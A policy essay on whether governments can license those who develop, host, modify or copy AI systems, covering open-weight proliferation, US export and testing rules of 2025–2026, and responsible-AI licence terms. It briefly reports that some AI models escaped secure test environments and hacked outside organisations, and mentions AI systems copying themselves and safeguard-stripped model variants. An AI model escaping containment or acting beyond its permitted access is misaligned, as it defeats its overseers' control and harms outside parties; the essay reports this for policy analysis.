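# Licensing those who make and copy AI systems: can it work when designs are public, printable or self-copying?

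## What a production licence would have to control

A production licence is a public authority's permission to make, copy or supply a product, which is illegal without it. Drug makers, airlines, power stations and banks all need roughly this kind of permission. Lawyers and policy researchers who propose licences for artificial intelligence (AI) usually want to license the developer, who designs or trains the original system. But strangers can copy the files of many AI systems, and a workshop can print some of the machines that AI steers. A government could therefore also, or instead, license the replicator, who makes more working copies of a system that someone else designed. Replicators include a website that runs a model for its customers, a hobbyist who alters one at home and a workshop that builds a drone around one. Whether a licence could bind them depends first on what they need to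 make a copy.

### From training to machine

An AI model consists mostly of its weights, a very long list of numbers. CFG's *Can open weight models ever be safe*, an analysis from a European think tank, describes them as the parameters that define a model's behaviour. Developers set the weights through training, which for a language model typically starts with predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. Over weeks or months, the developer's computers adjust the weights to improve the predictions.

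Nearly all the expense is in creating the model. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) put the cost of creating the most advanced models at tens of millions of dollars, and noted that using a finished model is vastly cheaper. Copying one costs little more than the disk space and the internet connection. They argued that far more people can therefore afford to misuse an advanced model than to create one. A copied model still needs a computer able to run it. In 2023 the leading models seldom ran on consumer hardware, though some impressive ones already ran offline on portable devices.

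Shevlane (2022) points out in *Structured Access* that a file of model weights is both information, which people can inspect, copy and share, and a tool that does practical work on the right computer. Product law covers tools, but it has rarely been applied to tools that are distributed as information.

Several steps lie between training and use, and different people take them.

| Step | What happens | Who acts |
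|---|---|---|
| Training | Computers adjust the weights on a large body of data | The developer |
| Release | The developer opens an online service or publishes the weights | The developer |
| Hosting | A service stores the file for download or runs it for customers | The host |
| Fine-tuning | Further training changes the model's behaviour, usually at a small fraction of the original cost | Anyone with the file and enough computing power, or a customer whom the developer allows to do it remotely |
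| Running | A computer loads the weights and responds to requests | Hosts, firms, private users |
| Building in | Someone installs the model in a phone, robot, drone or medical device | Manufacturers, workshops, hobbyists |

How a developer releases a model largely determines how much control it keeps. If it holds the weights on its own servers, it can vet customers, monitor their requests and withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. The developer loses these powers if it publishes the weights, because anyone can download the resulting open-weight model and pass on copies that the developer cannot take back. CFG counts thousands of "uncensored" variants on Hugging Face, the best-known host, all of them copies deliberately modified to remove the safeguards.

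Released models usually come with a copyright licence, which is easily confused with a production licence. A copyright licence sets out a rights holder's terms for using or copying a work. It is a private permission, which the rights holder can relax, sell or decline to enforce. A production licence comes from a public authority, and no developer can waive it. After a medicine's patent expires, for example, the inventor can no longer stop other firms from copying the molecule, but those firms still need the regulator's approval to make and sell it. AI models have mostly had private terms but no public licence. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMa, a language model whose weights researchers could apply for. Within a week, as Anderljung and colleagues recount, users had posted the weights on several websites in breach of the terms.

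### How copies multiply

Downloading is the simplest way to copy an AI system. Each copy is as good as the original and can itself be copied, so anyone who receives one can become a supplier.

When the product is a physical object, such as a drone, workshops have to fabricate each copy. The design may be public and free, but every unit takes material, machine time and some skill to make, even for someone who already has one. Suppliers of the material or the machines may be able to check what their customers make. Shevlane gives the example of laboratories that print DNA to order and have to screen what customers request, and of calls to build locks into the printing machines.

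An AI system might also make a separate working copy of itself without human help. Researchers have begun to test how far current systems can do this. Nobody would apply for a licence before such a copy was made, so the licensing duty would have to fall on whoever runs the system or whoever owns the computer where the new copy starts up.

Rebuilding is different from all of these, though it can have the same effect. In November 2022 researchers released OpenFold, which matched the abilities of AlphaFold 2, a protein-structure model that DeepMind had announced two years before. A rule against unlicensed copying of AlphaFold 2 would not have covered OpenFold. In March 2023 a Stanford team spent less than $600 fine-tuning LLaMA on sample answers from an OpenAI model to try to recreate ChatGPT. Anderljung and colleagues list both as cases of proliferation, but note later research showing that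 this cheap method falls short of the larger model.

### The argument over licensing, 2023–2024

The case for licensing AI took its present shape in 2023, before most current models existed. Anderljung and colleagues, a large group that included academics, policy researchers and several people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, considered only "frontier" models, which they defined as highly capable general-purpose models whose abilities could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They argued that such abilities can appear without warning, that safeguards on a deployed model can fail, and that models spread quickly to people whom no regulator can reach. A licence lets an authority carry out checks before any harm is done, whereas fines come afterwards.

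Two kinds of licence have been proposed. Under a deployment licence, a developer could release a new frontier model widely only after showing that it met set safety standards, much as a company may sell a drug only after proper testing. A development licence would apply earlier, before or during training. One reason to license development is that thieves can take a model before its release. Another is that companies already use unreleased models internally and try them out on hired testers, which blurs the line between development and deployment. To get a development licence, a developer might have to show strong security against theft and assess the risks before each new training run.

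One precedent that Anderljung and colleagues cite comes close to a licence for replicators. The US Federal Select Agent Program requires most people who possess, use or transfer certain dangerous germs and toxins to register with the government, follow handling rules and accept inspections. It binds every holder, regardless of who first isolated the germ. For AI, however, Anderljung and colleagues placed the duty on developers. They noted that if the law applied only above some amount of training computation (they mention 10^26 operations), one company could publish a model just below the threshold and somebody else could train it past that point. They suggested minimal requirements for publishing models that fall short of the threshold by a factor of ten or a hundred, which would again put the burden on the original developer. They also thought that licensing the systems of 2023 could burden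 developers out of proportion to the risk.

*Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2023; in print 2024) starts from everyday harms such as biased hiring tools, inaccurate scoring and intrusive face recognition. Under its scheme, a high-risk system is unlawful until its provider has shown that it is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable, and a public authority has approved it. The paper's best argument is that once a product is in wide use, a regulator can do harm by banning it as well as by leaving it alone, and a check before sale avoids this dilemma. In early 2023 the Italian data protection authority banned Replika, a companion chatbot, and then ChatGPT, after many people had come to rely on them, and some users suffered distress.

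They conceded that their standard might not seem possible to administer right away, and proposed starting with the most troubling practices of the largest companies. They also expected free-expression objections, at least in the United States, and replied that a licence can resemble the permit a city requires for a parade. That reply would be harder to defend if the licence covered copying a file, because the file is information as well as a tool.

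The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan rejected the whole approach in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, also in 2023. They argued that malicious developers would ignore the requirement, so a government would have to monitor data centres for large training runs. As training costs fell (44-fold between 2012 and 2019 for an image classifier of fixed performance), the monitoring would have to become more and more intrusive and would need unprecedented international cooperation. Licensing would "buy a few years" at most, they wrote, and would leave advanced AI to a handful of companies. Thousands of applications would then share one model's security flaws, a job applicant rejected by one model might be rejected everywhere, and the licensed firms would gain even more influence in policy debates.

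*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that in 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended building the capacity to monitor them and act later. The paper also lists OpenAI and Anthropic as favouring closed frontier models, and Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face as favouring openness. This split lends some support to the suspicion that incumbents like licensing for commercial reasons.

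The objection that a licence only gains time is weaker if people use that time well. Anderljung and colleagues compare holding back a dangerous model to keeping a software flaw quiet until the manufacturer has repaired it, and on that view a two-year delay could be well worth having. But the delay may not last "a few years". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, stated in a November update that open-weight models lagged less than a year behind the leading closed ones. A country that licensed only its own developers might find a freely downloadable equivalent from elsewhere within months.

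Licensing replicators seems more likely to concentrate power than licensing developers. Anderljung and colleagues admitted that licensing could centralise power, and wanted it paired with safeguards against abuse of market dominance. But their scheme would apply to companies with tens of millions of dollars to spend, and Malgieri and Pasquale would start with the largest firms. A licence to copy, host or modify AI systems would apply to small hosts, university groups and people working in garages, who are least able to handle the paperwork.

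### Four conditions for a control point

A control point is a step in making or copying a system where the law can require permission or a check. The idea has a long history outside AI. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold people, such as accountants whose clients commit fraud, liable for wrongs they did not commit but might have prevented. Jonathan Zittrain's *A History of Online Gatekeeping* argues that intermediaries who carry, host or index other people's content made it possible to regulate the internet lightly and still curb its worst harms.

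From the way copies spread, and from the objections to licensing, four conditions follow for a control point to work:

1. Copying cannot bypass it.
2. Its operators are few and identifiable.
3. They can tell dangerous production from harmless production.
4. There is no adequate supply beyond the law's reach, and that includes the installed base, the copies already in people's hands when the rule takes effect.

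A medicine factory meets these conditions fairly well and a downloadable model file meets them badly.

A licence for medicine factories is hard to bypass because making tablets takes ingredients, equipment and trained staff, so a rule about factories covers most of the ways new tablets are made. A licence for copying AI models is easier to bypass because anyone who has a model file already has everything needed to make another. Holding back one component rarely helps. Shevlane describes a chatbot called DialoGPT, which Microsoft researchers published without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its answers were often offensive. Determined users could find substitute code online. A model that stays on the developer's servers is much closer to the factory case. Unless somebody steals the model, a customer can use it for years without acquiring anything to copy.

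Factories are few, large and hard to move, and an inspector can visit them. Hosts of model files may be few enough to license, but the people who download from them are too numerous and leave little trace. IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks recommends solutions*, a summary of an international safety assessment published in February 2026, notes that misuse of open-weight models is especially hard to prevent and to trace. Anderljung and colleagues accepted this limit on their own proposal, saying that if millions of people could create frontier models, governments might do better to regulate how people use them and to build defences.

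Model files do worst on the condition that dangerous production can be told from harmless production, in part because the same weights serve both purposes. A laboratory can test a batch of tablets against a specification, but no test of a copied file will reveal whether its new owner means to write company memos or propaganda. According to Shevlane, no level of disclosure allows only good uses, because anyone who knows enough to use the technology can use it as they please. Malgieri and Pasquale avoid this problem by licensing particular uses. For example, software can detect signs of Parkinson's disease in the way a person moves a computer mouse. Under their scheme, a doctor could obtain a licence to draw that inference, but a firm intending to discriminate could not. Licensing each use makes harm easier to judge, but it is harder to police because there are far more users than hosts, and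 so more licence holders.

Medicines regulators also face unlicensed supply, including counterfeit pills. But a counterfeit may be weak or contaminated, so patients and pharmacies have their own reasons to prefer the licensed product, and customs officers can open a parcel. An unlicensed copy of a model is identical to the licensed one and crosses a border in seconds. Anderljung and colleagues suggested applying the rules to any model that people in a country can use, wherever its developer is based. This gives regulators some control over a foreign company that wants customers there, but very little over a file on a foreign server that nobody is trying to sell. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats open-weight misuse as a matter of shared international interest because the risks spread across borders, irreversibly, once a developer has released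 the weights.

The start date of a licensing rule matters a good deal, because a licence that begins after a model's weights are released leaves every copy already downloaded working as before. If a regulator closes a drug factory, patients will have used up the tablets already sold, or thrown out the expired ones, within a few years. Downloaded weights do not run out, though they may lose their appeal as newer models overtake them.

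## Open-weight models and pre-release testing in the United States

The US federal government has twice designed controls for the weights of advanced AI models, and both times it excluded weights that anyone can download. An export rule of January 2025 would have required a licence to send certain closed models abroad, and an executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary testing before release. Some states have passed their own laws in the meantime.

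### The export rule of January 2025

In its last days the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a Commerce Department rule that mostly concerned exports of AI chips. It also would have required a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure that Anderljung and colleagues had mentioned in 2023. This requirement applied to whoever exported the weights, so it could have covered a host or a customer holding a copy as well as the developer. In that respect it was closer to a licence for replicators than anything in the 2026 order.

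The rule exempted published weights. US export law has long excluded freely available technology, and requiring a licence to send a file abroad achieves little when foreigners can download it themselves. The department also exempted closed models less capable than the best open-weight ones, so every strong new open model would have freed some closed models from control. A developer could in principle have avoided the licence requirement by publishing its model's weights, though few companies would give away a very expensive product for that reason.

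In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, days before most of it was due to take effect. Officials said the rule would have held back American innovation and burdened companies with new requirements. As a result, nobody learned whether requiring a licence would have kept any model weights in the United States.

### What the June 2026 order provides

The 2026 testing programme grew out of worry about hacking. In April Anthropic warned that its new model Mythos was good at finding flaws in software, and strictly limited who could use it. The administration's work on AI safety accelerated after that warning, according to *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that some officials publicly likened the oversight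 they had in mind to an "FDA for AI". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a medicine, so a true AI equivalent would have been a production licence.

President Trump signed a much milder measure on 2 June. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified set of tests for "advanced cyber capabilities" and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency decides how well a model must do on the tests to count as a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model meets that threshold, give the government access to it, and help choose "trusted partners" who will use it early to better secure critical infrastructure.

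The government may have access to models for "up to 30 days before they plan to release such models" to "other trusted partners". Under this wording, the period comes before the first outside partners receive the model, which might be some time before the public does. *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, by the law firm King & Spalding, instead describes it as 30 days before public release. A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

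Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section lets the government make anyone obtain a licence, clearance or permit before developing, publishing, releasing or distributing a new AI model. In a social media post that King & Spalding quote, the White House added that it was not conducting oversight of AI models, because that would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

The clause means only that this section does not create a power to require licences, and section 5 preserves whatever authority other laws already give to agencies. Congress could still pass a licensing law without contradicting the clause. But the list of activities is broad. It includes distributing models, so the disclaimer covers websites that host new models as well as the developers. The list does not mention people who alter or run a model they have downloaded.

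Section 4 covers those people. It directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting, under existing fraud and hacking laws, anyone who uses AI to break into computers. These laws apply equally to a developer's paying customer and to somebody running a modified copy at home. But prosecutors can generally act only after someone has committed or attempted the crime, and they have to find that person.

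How voluntary the testing is depends on the company. Ramkumar (2026), in the Wall Street Journal report *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, found that some industry executives thought skipping the review was risky, particularly if someone raised safety concerns afterwards. OpenAI had delayed its latest class of tools while officials finished the framework. A legal commentary on Mondaq similarly suggested that taking part might be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that stayed out would risk its reputation and invite national security scrutiny. These pressures affect firms that have a reputation to protect and business in Washington. They would have little effect on a foreign start-up and none on an anonymous hobbyist who publishes altered weights.

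### The exemption for open models

On 4 August officials met staff from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to go through the finished framework, which the White House did not publish. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, from people briefed on the meetings, that the framework defines a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It leaves out open models and states that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release. For closed models, the officials asked for versions as close as possible to the public release. These would be kept in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them.

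News reports focused on different consequences of the same definition. Ramkumar presented the exemption as a gap for US companies that publish weights, such as Nvidia, while Bloomberg emphasised that Chinese rivals would escape the tests.

The exemption looked provisional from the start. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials had told the industry the same day that they were considering extending the programme to open-weight models. By 13 August the White House was reportedly preparing to include powerful open models, according to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026). The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not easily check what had come of these plans.

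The secrecy also caused a dispute. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, described a coalition from the left and the right that wanted the text published, and noted that the officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. One critic quoted by Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, called the framework a "licensing regime". That is legally wrong, because a company that ignores the framework breaks no rule. But a small developer cannot plan for a test whose threshold is classified, while the large companies at least know roughly what the government will ask of them. Kapoor and Narayanan feared that licensing would entrench a few firms, and an unpublished voluntary scheme could do the same to some extent, without the legal force that might have justified it.

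Extending the framework to open models might also change very little, depending on how officials set the threshold. According to Axios, the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". If the phrase means the best models of the moment, an open model that trails the leaders by a few months would never qualify, however dangerous it was. The order would also allow a fixed threshold, set at the level of ability where serious harm becomes likely. Only a fixed threshold would make including open models matter much, because they would eventually reach it. Many other models would reach it too, so officials would have to test more models every year, including some from small developers.

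Developers who give up the most control currently face the fewest demands under the framework. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers, where it can still correct mistakes, is asked to wait up to 30 days, while one that publishes equally capable weights need not submit anything. This difference probably will not persuade OpenAI or Anthropic to give their best models away, since they make their money by selling access, but it could matter more to a company that is undecided.

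### Kimi K3 and the shutdown of Fable 5

In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot publicly released the weights of its Kimi K3 model. Bloomberg reported that the model was strong enough to shake investors' confidence that the US lead in AI would last. American officials accused Moonshot of acquiring Nvidia chips illegally and of extracting data from US models.

Before publishing K3, Moonshot could have delayed it, removed some of its abilities through further training, or offered it only through its own servers. After publication, it could do these things only with later models. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reports a joint statement in which thirty-two companies and industry organisations that support open weights acknowledged that released weights are beyond the original developer's control and that modified versions are difficult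 to trace or reverse.

Anysphere, the American company behind the Cursor coding tool, based a coding model of its own on Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, reports this from a congressional study of November 2026. Anysphere is both a replicator and a developer, because it trained its copy further and made the result proprietary. Under the August definition, officials could ask to test Anysphere's closed model if it were state-of-the-art, but the Chinese weights it was built on would stay exempt.

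Once a model's weights are public, governments can still test it and no longer need the developer's help. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing unit in the Commerce Department, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro model in May 2026. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) treats the unit's work on DeepSeek's open models as a way to help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. A published warning may well influence a bank choosing a supplier, but a criminal can also use it to find a model that is unusually good at hacking.

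The United States had no chance to act on K3 even before its release. Its developer, Moonshot, is in China, and a programme built on voluntary cooperation has little to offer a company in a rival country. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). (Qwen is another family of open Chinese models.) A government can make a developer act only up to the point of release, and only if the developer answers to that government.

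The developer of a closed model, by contrast, can switch it off for every customer at once. Something like this happened to Anthropic's models in 2026. Ramkumar mentions the shutdown of two versions of Mythos, and by early August the Journal had reported the end of what it called the "Fable ban", named after the model Fable 5. Section 3 of the June order does not authorize anyone to suspend a model, so a compulsory shutdown would have needed another legal basis.

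Switching a model off also causes problems, as Italy's sudden bans of Replika and ChatGPT did, but the developer can repair a fault and restore the service. Neither Moonshot nor any government could switch off Kimi K3.

Pre-release testing does not cover every risk from a closed model, either. In the weeks before the August meeting, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that, during testing, some of their models had escaped secure environments and hacked outside organisations. To prevent such incidents, a government would need something closer to the development licence that Anderljung and colleagues discussed.

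### What a lead of four to seven months is worth

A rule that covers only closed models protects people for about as long as open models take to catch up. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. It also cites signs that the gap is narrowing.

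Suppose that government testers find a dangerous hacking ability in a closed American model a month before its release, and the developer agrees to block it for ordinary customers. If open models keep to the estimated pace, anyone will be able to download a similar ability four to seven months after the release, and any block the open developer adds may not last. The testers would therefore have five to eight months' notice. However, if the review delays the closed release by a full month and open developers carry on as before, the closed developer's lead shrinks to three to six months. Some open developers train on the outputs of closed models, so a later closed release would slow them down too.

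Five to eight months is too short to keep an ability out of circulation, but it may be long enough to prepare for it. Other parts of the June order support that preparation. They create a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs, and they direct officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. If a closed model finds a thousand flaws in widely used software, defenders can start fixing them before an open model finds the same ones. The benefit depends largely on how fast defenders install the repairs, since a hospital that takes a year to update its systems gains little from half a year's notice.

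The estimate covers only hacking, and open models may lag by more or less in other dangerous fields, such as help with biological weapons. It also compares only the leading open and closed models, and Hedlin notes that some open models need specialised hardware, which delays a poor attacker longer than a rich one. Still, a rule covering only closed models looks much more useful as an early warning than as a barrier.

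Demand for open models is already large. According to OpenRouter figures cited by Uren, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, accounted for 60 per cent of American usage in August on that service, which passes requests on to different models. Global Times' *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, gives a similar figure of 54 per cent on 25 August for Vercel, a rival service. Neither service covers the whole market, because both miss companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic and people who run downloaded models on their own machines. That private use would be the hardest to detect under a licence for replicators.

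### Compulsory tests, promotion or graded release

The fullest case against restrictions is in the industry statement of July 2026, whose signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Hugging Face. They argued that open weights let an organisation keep its data in-house, adapt a model to its own task and avoid dependence on one supplier, and that open weights also put pressure on prices. They also argued that attackers increasingly use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to find and repair the same weaknesses. They expected many independent teams to spot more flaws than one company would, and said that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

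Some of the signatories have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and free models encourage people to buy more of them. But the argument about defenders stands on its own merits. A hospital's security team may not be allowed to send details of its network to an outside company, and an open model lets it work privately. The price difference is also real: the congressional study that Uren describes found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much as Chinese ones for the same quantity of text. (The comparison covers models accessed through an online service, and leaves out the cost of running one yourself.)

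These are mostly arguments against prohibition, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for mandatory government safety reviews of both open and closed models. Developers could still publish a model that passed. The sharpest disagreement is over models that fail. The developer of a closed model can add filters or restrict some abilities to vetted customers, but the developer of an open one may have to retrain it, delay it or keep it closed. The same compulsory test would therefore burden open developers much more, so the signatories' fear of "premature restrictions" is reasonable even if nobody intends a ban.

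Officials are divided along related lines. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said that a regulatory regime would strangle growth and be obsolete within 48 hours. On the day of the exemption, he also told a security conference that the administration wanted to make American open-source AI the world's preferred choice. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) noted that it was unclear how the government would assess the risks of the technology it hoped to spread. Cairncross's objection about speed is strong against a detailed technical rulebook but weaker against a duty to submit to testing, because testers can change the tests without changing the duty.

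Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an independent body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American stockbrokers and is funded by the firms it oversees. AI companies would have a significant say over safety reviews. Brokers generally cannot do business with the public without joining FINRA, so a close copy for AI would in effect be a licensing system. It would suit an industry of a few dozen companies better than a large number of people modifying downloaded files. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted oversight moved to a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned".

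The bill on open models that has moved furthest would promote them. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, listed in PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th)* (2026), reached the House on 27 August and passed a subcommittee five days later. It would direct the Commerce Department to find and remove barriers to American open models, and to publish assessments of leading models from "foreign adversaries". According to the sponsor's press release, *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026), the assessments would cover matters such as data security, censorship, safeguards against misuse and help with chemical or biological weapons. His summary mentions no requirement for Americans to get permission before hosting, altering or running a foreign model. Global Times accuses the bill's supporters of double standards, because the bill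 would publicise the risks of foreign models while promoting domestic ones. The complaint is self-interested, but where a model's developer is based does not determine whether the model can help a hacker.

Hedlin and Uren both want the United States to build competitive open models of its own. The safety argument for this is that American developers, unlike Moonshot, are within reach of American law and persuasion, so if customers moved to American models, testing before release would cover more of what they use. The congressional study describes the particular dangers of Chinese models only vaguely and cautions that ordinary security tests might miss them. Uren is sceptical of these dangers and notes that American firms already take precautions. The delivery company DoorDash treats a model's output as untrusted and checks model files against cryptographic hashes, short codes that change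 if anyone alters the file. A matching hash proves that the file is the one the supplier published, but not that it is safe.

Graded release is meant to keep the benefits of open weights while postponing the risks. A developer first offers the model through its own servers, then publishes the weights if nothing alarming turns up. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) would reward this approach by giving companies some protection from antitrust law in return for a schedule of open releases, each following an independent evaluation of the risks. Companies would then have a reason to accept the evaluation without a licensing law. The protection would attract companies that want to cooperate with their competitors, but offer little to a foreign developer or to a small one with no antitrust worries.

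An evaluator would also have to decide how much risk is too much, and foreign open models complicate the decision. One sensible standard is how much a release adds to the abilities anyone can already download. Once K3 was public, an American model of equal ability would add little, so it would pass. The most permissive capable developer in the world would then effectively set the standard for everyone else, much as the best open-weight model would have set the lower limit of the 2025 export rule. A stricter standard would hold back American models while equally dangerous Chinese ones remained available, which the signatories of the July statement would call pointless. Neither problem can be solved unless the countries with leading developers agree on a common threshold.

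### State laws and later copiers

States have gone further than the federal government in imposing compulsory duties on AI developers. New York and California have passed laws on frontier models, as Pillsbury (2026) notes, and a bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily suspend some state AI laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The largest of these developers must publish a safety framework and explain how they assess catastrophic risks, but they do not need the state's approval before releasing a model. New York's RAISE Act also places its main duties on large developers.

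California's definition of a frontier developer counts the computation used for fine-tuning as well as for the original training run. A company that downloaded an open model and used 10^26 operations to improve it could therefore become a frontier developer itself. Almost nobody who modifies a model uses anywhere near that much. A hobbyist who removes the safeguards from a downloaded model might use less than a millionth of it, and a website that only stores the file uses none. The law covers neither of them, although the version they distribute may be more dangerous than the original, whose developer had to publish a safety framework.

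## Licence terms attached to released models

California's law does not cover a hobbyist who removes a model's safeguards or a website that hosts the result. The original developer can try to bind both through its copyright licence, by requiring each recipient to impose the same terms on the next. If this chain of licences holds, it binds later recipients as firmly as the first.

In *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2022) proposed using licence terms to control what people do with AI. They wanted to help developers who did not want to withhold a model but worried about releasing it without conditions. Such licences are called responsible AI licences, or RAILs.

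### A responsible AI licence, clause by clause

BigScience (2022), an open research collaboration, adapted its Open RAIL-M licence from one it had written for its language model BLOOM. Under the licence, a "derivative" can be a fine-tuned copy or a separate model trained on the original's answers so that it performs similarly. "Distribution" includes running the model as an online service, so the terms apply to hosts as well as to people who share the file.

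Clause 2 lets anyone copy, alter and distribute the model free of charge, subject to the other terms. Under clause 4, anyone who distributes a copy or a derivative must include the use restrictions as an "enforceable provision" in any agreement that governs it, hand over the licence, mark changed files and keep the copyright notices. Clause 5 forbids the restricted uses and requires each user to impose the same ban on their own users.

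An attachment to the licence lists 13 restricted uses. Several are usually illegal anyway, such as exploiting children or breaking any applicable law. Others go further than most laws by forbidding anyone to use the model to give medical advice, predict whether a person will commit a crime, or publish text without disclosing that a machine wrote it. The ban on medical advice has no exception for a hospital that has tested the model thoroughly.

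BigScience was less thorough about what happens after a breach. Under its licence's only express termination clause, a user who brings a patent suit over the model loses the patent rights that the licence gave. Clause 2 makes the copyright permission "irrevocable" but also "subject to" the licence's terms, so one could argue that the permission doesn't cover misuse. A later RAIL text in ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue of software licences, makes compliance with the use restrictions a condition of the permission. This could let the copyright holder sue a user who breaks them for infringement, when breaking a promise would ordinarily support only a claim for breach of contract.

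Clause 7 reserves a right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but a downloaded file normally has no connection through which the developer could exercise that right.

### Meta's Llama terms

Under Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement*, anyone who distributes the model must include the agreement and an attribution notice. They must also display "Built with Llama" and start the name of any model they make from it with "Llama". The naming rule makes a compliant copy easy to trace.

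The agreement incorporates a separate list of forbidden uses, Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), which includes military work, weapons, malware, fraud and the operation of critical infrastructure. The policy also forbids intentionally removing safety measures, which seems to rule out an "uncensored" Llama. Meta provides an email address for reporting violations, so it relies at least partly on other people to notice them. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, by Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), lists termination as the sanction for breaking the policy. Termination ends the user's permission to use the model but does not delete their copy.

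Other terms have little to do with safety. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before Llama 4's release must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta may refuse. Fortune (2023) described the same clause in Llama 2 as a move to lock out rivals. The clause doesn't apply to firms that pass the threshold later, because Meta counts users only at the release date. For models that handle images as well as text, the policy grants no rights to companies based in the European Union or individuals who live there, although they may use products that contain such a model.

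Apache 2.0 and MIT, two standard licences from open-source software, contain no list of forbidden uses.

| | Open RAIL-M | Llama 4 | Apache 2.0 | MIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | 13 listed uses | A long list in a separate policy | None | None |
| Duties when passing on a copy | Impose the use restrictions, include the licence, mark changes, keep notices | Include the agreement, credit Llama in notices and names | Include the licence, mark changes, keep notices | Keep the copyright and licence notice |
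| Limit on large firms | None | Separate licence above 700 million monthly users at release | None | None |
| Express loss of rights | Patent rights, after a patent suit | The whole permission, after a breach | Patent rights, after a patent suit | None |

A licence with even a mild restriction on use is not open source under the accepted definition, which forbids discrimination against any field of work. Contractor and colleagues cite the licence for JSON, a common data format, which adds one sentence to otherwise MIT-style wording: "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." Lawyers understand this sentence to break the definition, and it would also be very hard to enforce because most users can persuade themselves that they are not evil.

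### What the most downloaded models require

Chae and colleagues studied the 500 open-weight models with the most downloads on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. They examined each model's licence, any use policy, and its model card, which is the developer's description of the model. Permissive licences covered 307 of the models (61.4 per cent), mostly Apache 2.0 (223 models) and MIT (63). Only 106 models (21.2 per cent) had a use policy in the card or the licence, so for most of the sample, later copiers face no use restriction.

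The permissively licensed models include Alibaba's Qwen family, which made up 19.2 per cent of the sample and mostly uses Apache 2.0. Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen, but the researchers left it out of their count because neither the model cards nor the licences refer to it. They doubt that such a policy binds anyone. A company in a dispute with Alibaba could cite Apache 2.0, which already grants broad rights without conditions on use, and American courts have been sceptical of terms that a user could reach only through a link and never accepted.

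The sample covers only one website, and downloads are a rough measure of use, since a host may download a model once and run it for millions of people. Counting every model, popular or not, gives a different impression. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) examined 174,163 licensed repositories on Hugging Face in January 2024. RAILs accounted for 24 per cent of them, up from 1 per cent in September 2022, and ranked second to Apache by number of repositories and fourth by downloads.

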